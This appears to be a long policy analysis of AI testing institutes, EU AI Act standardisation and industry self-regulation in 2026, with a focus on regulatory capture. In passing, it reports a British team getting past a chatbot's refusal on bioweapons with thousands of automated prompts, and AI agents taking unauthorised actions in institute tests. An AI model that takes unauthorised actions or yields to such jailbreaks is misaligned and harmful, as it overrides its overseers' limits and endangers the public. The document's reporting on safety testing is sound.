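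In 2026 the centre lost most of its independence. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials had the announcement taken down. In June the officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

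By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

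Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said in November that CAISSI had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The head of NIST was filling in as director, and the centre had stopped publishing research. Two former officials told Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute their findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. No extra money had arrived by 30 November, when Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gave the same budget figure.

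### The testing agreements and the June 2026 order

Under a typical testing agreement, a developer lets an institute use a model before release, and the institute tells the developer what it found. The New York Times watched a British team ask a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, but the team then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. After such a test, the developer tries to fix the weakness and tells the institute what it has done.

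OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have agreements of this kind with Britain. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in August 2026 that the institute saw almost every frontier model before release. The American centre has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave American security agencies the leading role. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers, under which a developer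 can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is building is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
3. help the government choose those partners.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, so a company that refuses access breaks no rule. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a company could offer two days. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) warns that, because the threshold is classified, the government can widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

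*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump postponed this order in May, after the White House had invited AI executives to the signing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, so those officials got most of the reduction they wanted. The only other notable difference BGR mentions is that the signed order adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted, so the May draft was probably already voluntary.

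The shorter period is better evidence of industry influence than most of what critics cite, because there is a known request and a change in the text. But BGR does not show that the request caused the change. It is also unclear how much time a good test needs. The British institute published results on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the model was announced, but a harder or less familiar test could take much longer.

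### How an institute could be captured without bribery

The institutes depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, information about those models and many of their recruits. Other regulators also rely on information from firms, but they can often legally require it.

Suppose an institute discovers, a week before a launch, that a model's safeguards are easy to break. The company wants the finding kept private. If officials publish it anyway, the company can give them less time with its next model, or none. Suppose also that the officials value publishing the finding as much as testing one model, and expect to test eight more of the company's models. They then do better by staying silent if publishing carries more than a one in eight chance of losing access to those models. Nobody has offered them money or a job, and they may sincerely believe that keeping access protects the public.

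*Safety first?*, a 2024 report by the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, cited press accounts that three of the four major developers had failed to give the British government's AI safety institute the early access it requested.

Companies also do not tell the British researchers how they train their leading models, so the researchers can struggle to check a company's explanation of a bad result. Britain increasingly relies on companies for non-cash help as well. In November 2026 it announced a separate biosecurity programme with £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*.

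Most of the British institute's staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. Some call the work a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Their most likely next employers include the companies they now test. Even those with no such plans may share the assumptions of former colleagues, which Kwak calls cultural capture. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, but rules about shares can't do much about conflicts that arise from friendships or future jobs.

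A company that withdraws from testing also loses free help in finding vulnerabilities, and may have to explain itself to the press. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found many vulnerabilities that developers fixed before release. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can test it like any other customer, so the threat of withdrawal is strongest for models that never go on general sale, such as Mythos, and for versions without the usual safeguards.

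### Unwelcome findings in Britain

Dependence has not stopped the British institute from publishing findings that embarrass developers. It has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. In 122 test runs in late July 2026, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute found no resulting harm outside the tests.

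On 1 December the institute published results for two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff had spent five months building a simulated company network called "Zero Energy", The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Both models broke through it, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours with no human help. The institute warned that the models' real abilities were probably greater. The network had no human defenders, and the models lacked their normal safeguards.

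OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That qualification is fair, but OpenAI may not have disliked the result, since a report that its model can do what no earlier one could may attract customers as well as regulators. The institute's findings of unauthorised actions and broken safeguards are better evidence of its independence, because no company benefits from looking careless.

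This record makes complete capture unlikely, but outsiders can't tell what the institute left out. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, Narayan (2026) declined to give a running commentary on which developers had given the institute early access. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute took almost two months to confirm the committee's request for a meeting.

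The institute's freedom to publish also depends on ministers. In late November it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI, and it released the letter because he asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A prime minister who found the warning inconvenient could have kept it private, because a directorate of a department has no separate right to publish.

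### Capture by industry and control by the White House

The best account of the American centre's silence suggests a cause other than capture. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, Cairncross and other officials stopped the publications while they implemented the June order. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model testing to give more weight to security. OpenAI took the other side and argued for preserving CAISI's power. Sacks warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow releases.

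OpenAI later urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This counts against the idea that the leading developers kept it short of money, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted a strict tester. A company might value honest tests that catch its mistakes. It might also prefer a small civilian centre it knows well to the NSA, which could delay a launch for reasons the agency cannot discuss. techUK, a British trade association, similarly asked for more funding for the AI Security Institute, and the government gave the institute another £120 million in the autumn budget. More money would help both bodies hire people, but it would not give them a right to see a model.

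The White House also disrupted testing in Britain. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation, so at first the company seemed to be using its power to withdraw from testing.

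Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so the policy can't have been that uniform. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's story on 24 September. Anthropic had held back its model for longer.

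Washington's request may have been reasonable if the models could find flaws in American systems that officials had not yet repaired. In any case, it is a poor example of industry capture, since a government was directing the companies. Even so, the British institute depended on voluntary access, which an informal request could interrupt because British law did not require the companies to provide it.

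Government control can, however, give companies a new place to lobby. Earlier in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then later relaxed them. CAISI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision. The president's advisers and several business leaders competed to shape it, and one White House economic official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Records of their conversations would be more useful for proving capture than CAISI's test reports.

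### Lowi's pattern

Lowi's complaint about authority without a legal standard hardly fits the institutes themselves, because they have little public authority to share with industry. According to Transformer, neither federal officials nor companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. In Britain, the institute's technology chief also advises the prime minister, which gives her influence but no power over developers. A company that captured an institute would mainly gain a reassuring report, though that could be valuable if it persuaded legislators to leave the company alone.

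The complaint fits the White House much better, since it has real power. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, only weeks after the June order had disclaimed compulsory licensing. A developer that has seen the government block a rival's model may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review, and it can't look up the threshold its own model must stay below.

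Bargaining with the affected firms is built into both countries' arrangements. Each testing agreement is a deal with one company, and the June order directs agencies to work with developers to design the framework and select trusted partners. Some technical discussion is unavoidable because testers must arrange access to a model. But developers also help decide who sees a model early, which affects how its benefits and risks are distributed. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, but it gives them no part in designing the framework and does not provide for public comment.

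The last feature, permanence, is missing. Despite OpenAI's support, the American centre lost a director in four days and lost its right to publish within weeks of announcing new agreements. A bill before Congress would write the centre's duties into law and authorise $20 million a year. That would make the centre harder for a president to sideline, but also harder to reform if companies later gained control of it.

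## European AI standards and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, gives officials legal powers that the British and American institutes lack, including the power to fine companies that break it. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. It states most of those duties in general terms, and a private committee writes the technical standards that fill in the details.

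The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), soon after the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft. They argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. These bodies knew about product safety but had little experience with fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Consumer groups had little influence over them, and the European Parliament could not veto a finished standard. Legislators later changed much of the draft but kept its reliance on standards.

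### How a duty becomes a detailed requirement

The EU has made product law in this way since 1985. For high-risk AI systems, the process has six steps:

1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, pass the Act.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards. These are private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries.
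3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard in working groups that try to reach consensus. Commission officials attend and advise but cannot vote.
4. The national organisations collect public comments on the draft and vote on it.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If it approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that its system meets the duties the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

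The European Commission described most of this process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A company may ignore a standard and show that it complies with the law in some other way, but it must then persuade regulators that its method is good enough. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

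The first AI standard to complete the process covers quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures for keeping its systems within the law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect on 14 October. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 35 standards that JTC 21 is still developing, including the one on risk management.

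### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the official text of the duty to manage risk. A provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and test the system against measures it chose beforehand. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges this or how much risk is too much.

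The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which requests standards on ten subjects, did not resolve these questions either. On risk management, it asks for specifications that cover everything in Article 9 and repeats the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. It sets no limit on risk, though it asks that standards in general include "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

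CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 put its draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) out for comment in May 2026. The draft describes how a provider should identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and monitor them after the product is on sale. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning that it offers advice and adds no requirements. The provider would therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, which the legislature and the Commission left open.

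Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One lets its software wrongly reject qualified women at a rate up to 1 percentage point higher than for qualified men. The other allows a gap of up to 5 points. Each company records its reasons, tests its software and stays within its own limit. Both might comply with a standard of this kind, although the second company's software treats women much worse. A regulator could still object that a 5-point gap breaks discrimination law or is worse than good software can achieve, so a company could not choose any limit it liked.

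It makes sense not to set a single number in the standard, because none would suit exam marking, medical diagnosis and a power grid alike. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. But an outside body usually has to approve the riskier medical devices before they go on sale, whereas the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

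The Commission may still find the draft too loose. Under its checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is hard to reconcile with letting each provider set its own limit.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who appeared to be members in its 2025 report *Bias baked in*.

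| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The researchers found most of these people through LinkedIn and could not confirm every claim of membership. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the researchers probably missed at least 57 people. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four from Microsoft.

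JTC 21 surveyed its own experts in March 2025 and got a different result. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The full results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access, and the Commission gave no response rate. How consultants were classified might explain the difference. If the Observatory had counted its 24 consultants as independents, industry's share would have fallen from 55 to 38 per cent. But consultants do not have to disclose which clients pay them to attend. The Commission had told the Observatory in January 2025 that industry still represented the majority of participants.

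The national committees' membership is better evidence, because they decide how their countries vote and some publish their member lists. In Britain, which still takes part in CEN and CENELEC, over half of the AI committee's 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. Even these lists understate the imbalance if an official on one national committee is right that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

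Participation takes money and time. Companies usually pay a membership fee to a national body, and experts cover their own travel. The European Trade Union Confederation's representative described following the work as a full-time job, and an expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents.

Suppose taking part in standards meetings requires one full-time expert, who costs €120,000 a year including travel. That is 6 per cent of sales for a start-up that sells €2 million of software a year, but about 0.001 per cent for a company that sells €10 billion. The start-up would also benefit from a good standard without attending, so it has a reason to free-ride.

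A large company can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told the Observatory that people from seven countries had supported the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. A company with an internal policy can offer it as the first draft of a standard, and the closer the final standard stays to that policy, the easier it will be for the company to meet.

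In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also found unbalanced participation and warned that the cost of following the standards could keep start-ups out of the market. One of the three runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of Germany's AI industry association, so this criticism does not come only from opponents of business.

The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in standards work. Their combined grants average about €4.2 million a year and cover all products, not just AI. None of the four can vote, but they have considerable influence. The small firms' organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The consumers' organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that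 ANEC contributed to the quality standard from the beginning.

The Commission responds to the charge of industry dominance by saying that standards need engineers and that companies are their main users. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Engineers are needed to draft tests, but they have no special authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. Publishing the experts' employers would also not exclude any engineers. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that important questions about transparency remained. She had not reported an outcome of her inquiry by October.

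### A standard that the Commission rejected

The clearest test of industry influence on JTC 21 so far was a dispute over quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an anonymous expert who worked on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. A company that operates worldwide would prefer to follow one standard everywhere.

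The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with risks to the organisation that uses it, which may weigh them against opportunity and profit, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to other people. The European Commission therefore ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through the text line by line to write a European standard instead.

If the expert's account is accurate, the companies asked for something specific and did not get it. This is evidence against the view that they control the process, and it shows that the Commission's power to reject a text matters. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that the companies wanted the delay, but offered no direct evidence. International work also kept much of its influence. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled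 international ones, and company employees had edited most of those whose editor was known.

The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if a standard is inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. If it rejects a standard, companies must wait for guidance on a law whose deadlines are approaching. The Commission therefore has more influence while its officials can still raise objections in the working groups than when it receives a finished standard that is already late. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, among other things.

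### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which they also missed.

That October, CEN and CENELEC took an exceptional measure to save time. If the public enquiry on a draft ended in approval, they would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Anyone in a member country may comment, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out, but a flawed standard may take effect before CEN and CENELEC address objections to it. An American agency, by contrast, must respond to significant comments before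 it issues a final rule.

In July 2026 the EU changed the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in listed fields, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
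| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. The postponement gave them part of what they wanted, but it is unclear how much the letter mattered. The standards were late, and small companies would have struggled to know what the law required without them, so officials might have chosen to wait even if no one had lobbied them. The people who lost from the delay, such as job applicants rejected by a biased system, had no part in the decision.

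### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document the models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines broadly. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements, because legislators wanted something quicker than a standard.

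The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code of practice and appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, model providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which other participants did not attend. Civil society groups could comment on each draft but had less chance to argue with the chairs directly.

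The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. Some requirements became weaker between drafts. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to assess, but the third draft moved it to an optional list. The final code partly reversed this by telling providers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, in addition to four that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. On copyright, the final code only encourages companies to publish a summary of their policy, which an earlier draft had required.

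These changes brought the code closer to the shorter, narrower one many providers wanted. But the chairs also had a legal reason to take discrimination off the compulsory list, because the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and even a simple program can discriminate. The American government had also lobbied against the code, so even a concession made under pressure may not have been a response to companies. The code still required outside evaluators to test the most capable models, with some exceptions, although large developers had objected to compulsory outside testing. To show that a company caused a particular change, one would have to compare its submission and workshop remarks with the chairs' reasons for the new wording.

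The chairs' independence is a safeguard. No company wrote the code, whereas Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord of 2026. But signing was voluntary, and the code would have achieved little if the leading developers had refused to sign it. The chairs therefore had a reason to make concessions even if nobody pressed them in private.

The developers that signed the code in summer 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

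Meta's refusal suggests that the code required more than some companies wanted to do, but it doesn't show that the code is strict. The safety chapter was a fairly small step for several of the others because it requires a written framework with risk thresholds, which they had already promised at Seoul. This may be agenda-setting, but it may equally be sensible drafting, since the company frameworks were almost the only working examples.

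### What the Commission can enforce

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

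These powers come from the Act, not the code, so Meta can be fined for failing to control systemic risks even though it refused to sign. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this in another way. The Omnibus states that the code gives no presumption of conformity, so the code protects companies less than a harmonised standard does.

The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's role to many AI systems built on a general-purpose model, when the same corporate group provides both. For these systems, the office can carry out inspections, impose fines and make a company's promises legally binding. It will need enough engineers to use these powers well, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to provide permanent expert staff, subject to the EU's budget.

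### How closely Europe follows Lowi's pattern

| Part of the pattern | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| No legal standard | Partly. The Act lists steps for managing risk but no acceptable level | Partly. The Act defines systemic risk broadly |
| Content settled by bargaining with firms | Largely. Company experts help to reach the consensus | Partly. Independent chairs wrote it but needed companies to sign |
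| Unorganised people left out | Mostly. Funded groups take part but cannot vote | Mostly. Civil society had less access to the chairs |
| Hard to undo | Partly. The Commission can withdraw recognition, but companies will have adapted | No. It can be revised, and companies can leave |

Harmonised standards come closer to Lowi's pattern than the voluntary commitments or the institutes do, because they are privately written texts that gain legal force. The phrase "judged to be acceptable" resembles the "just and reasonable" rates that Congress once told American agencies to set. Lowi expected the affected interests to bargain over what such a phrase meant, but the draft standard on risk management would let each provider decide alone, so companies would not even have to agree on a lenient limit.

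The comparison with the American recovery codes of 1933 is limited, because President Roosevelt could make a trade association's code binding on every firm in the industry. The AI Act originally gave the Commission a similar power to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but the Omnibus removed it. A harmonised standard does not bind anyone directly either, though the alternative of proving compliance independently may be too expensive for a small company.

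National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a published standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its legal effect. Doing so becomes harder once thousands of companies have built their procedures around the standard. The Act itself has been easier to change. Less than two years after it came into force, legislators amended it to give companies extra time and to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

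## Private auditors and an industry-run standards authority

The European code of practice and the 2026 White House accord both call for outsiders to check AI companies' safety work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that an outside check can reduce the conflict of interest in a company judging itself. But an evaluator with only a few paying clients, like the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose, may be reluctant to annoy any of them.

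A company can choose its evaluator and decide what the evaluator sees, even if it pays the evaluator nothing. In 2026 the leading developers also planned a joint body that would decide who counts as a qualified auditor.

### How Gujarat's auditors became more honest

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996 the state required many plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose its own and paid the fee.

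Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their article, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), covers 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery left about half of them under the old system and put the rest under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
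2. A common pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement was not due only to honest people joining.

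The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants.

The trial changed four things together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. Rechecking the auditors' measurements may have mattered a great deal. If a false report brings an auditor $500 of repeat business and getting caught costs $5,000 of future work, lying is profitable if nobody checks. If engineers recheck one reading in five, the expected loss is $1,000, which is more than the $500 gain.

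Gujarat's approach would be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can check a reading by putting a second instrument in the same chimney, but the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it notoriously difficult to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two honest teams may therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions and a regulator that could close a plant, whereas AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds. Finally, random assignment works best with many auditors, and if only four organisations can test a frontier model, each developer will soon know them all.

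### How the SEC supervises FINRA

Most of the 2026 proposals for a private AI regulator borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. Its history goes back to the recovery codes of 1933, which included one for investment bankers. After the Supreme Court ended the codes in *Schechter*, the bankers kept a voluntary version of the committee that had run theirs. In 1938 Congress let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and regulate their members under its supervision. FINRA's predecessor registered the next year, and FINRA took its present form in 2007.

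Brokers provide nearly all of FINRA's money. They pay fees that rise with their revenue, staff and trading, as well as fines and charges for registration and examinations. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that objects to an investigation can't withdraw its money without leaving the business.

FINRA must submit most of its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether they meet the standards in the Securities Exchange Act. The Act requires rules that aim to prevent fraud and protect investors, and forbids unnecessary burdens on competition. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA, and can amend its rules, remove its officers or revoke its registration.

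FINRA's public board members must outnumber its industry members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Public members may still have conflicts of interest that gradually move the board away from the public's priorities.

Critics think FINRA is lenient even with all these checks. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former head of FINRA's enforcement department, who said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, while SLCG, a consultancy, counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but zero is still surprisingly low.

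The law professor Andrew Tuch found in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014) that FINRA rarely disciplined investment bankers, a more powerful group, for misconduct in their work on corporate deals, although its rules cover them. This could be favouritism towards the largest members, or a reasonable choice of priorities, since a company that gets bad advice on a merger can hire lawyers more easily than a pensioner who loses her savings. In either case, a self-regulator can be active against small firms and still do little about large ones, and a regulator of frontier AI would deal mainly with large ones.

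### Hassabis's plan for an AI standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body modeled on FINRA, with federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive computing power and would compete with AI companies for staff. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

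The body would set scores on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the reviews had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass one before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The requirement would also apply to foreign and open models, but weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

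Companies would help design the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Until then, companies would have some influence over both the definition of a frontier model and the tests such models must undergo.

The proposal was popular at first. Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it. According to Kahn, even David Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Sacks attacked the idea a month later. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for making participation voluntary at first, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the system compulsory.

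Hassabis's critics mostly worried about who would pay. Like Hadfield and Clark, the Council on Foreign Relations points to the credit rating agencies as a warning. It recommends that funders outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. That seems sensible, because a company gains more from a loose definition of safety than from control over a server, but the plan still depends on finding the outside funding.

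The White House considered a version of the plan. Kahn cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body that the SEC would oversee. The SEC's existing powers concern securities, so Congress would probably have had to pass a law before the SEC could supervise AI testing as it supervises brokers.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

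The version with federal oversight stalled, and the companies went ahead without it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's tentative name and reports that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the administration.

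The authority was still a plan in late September 2026. The companies had not chosen a chief executive or a final name, and these reports do not show that the authority had members or had tested a model. The Information relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI's confirmation makes it fairly certain that the project was real.

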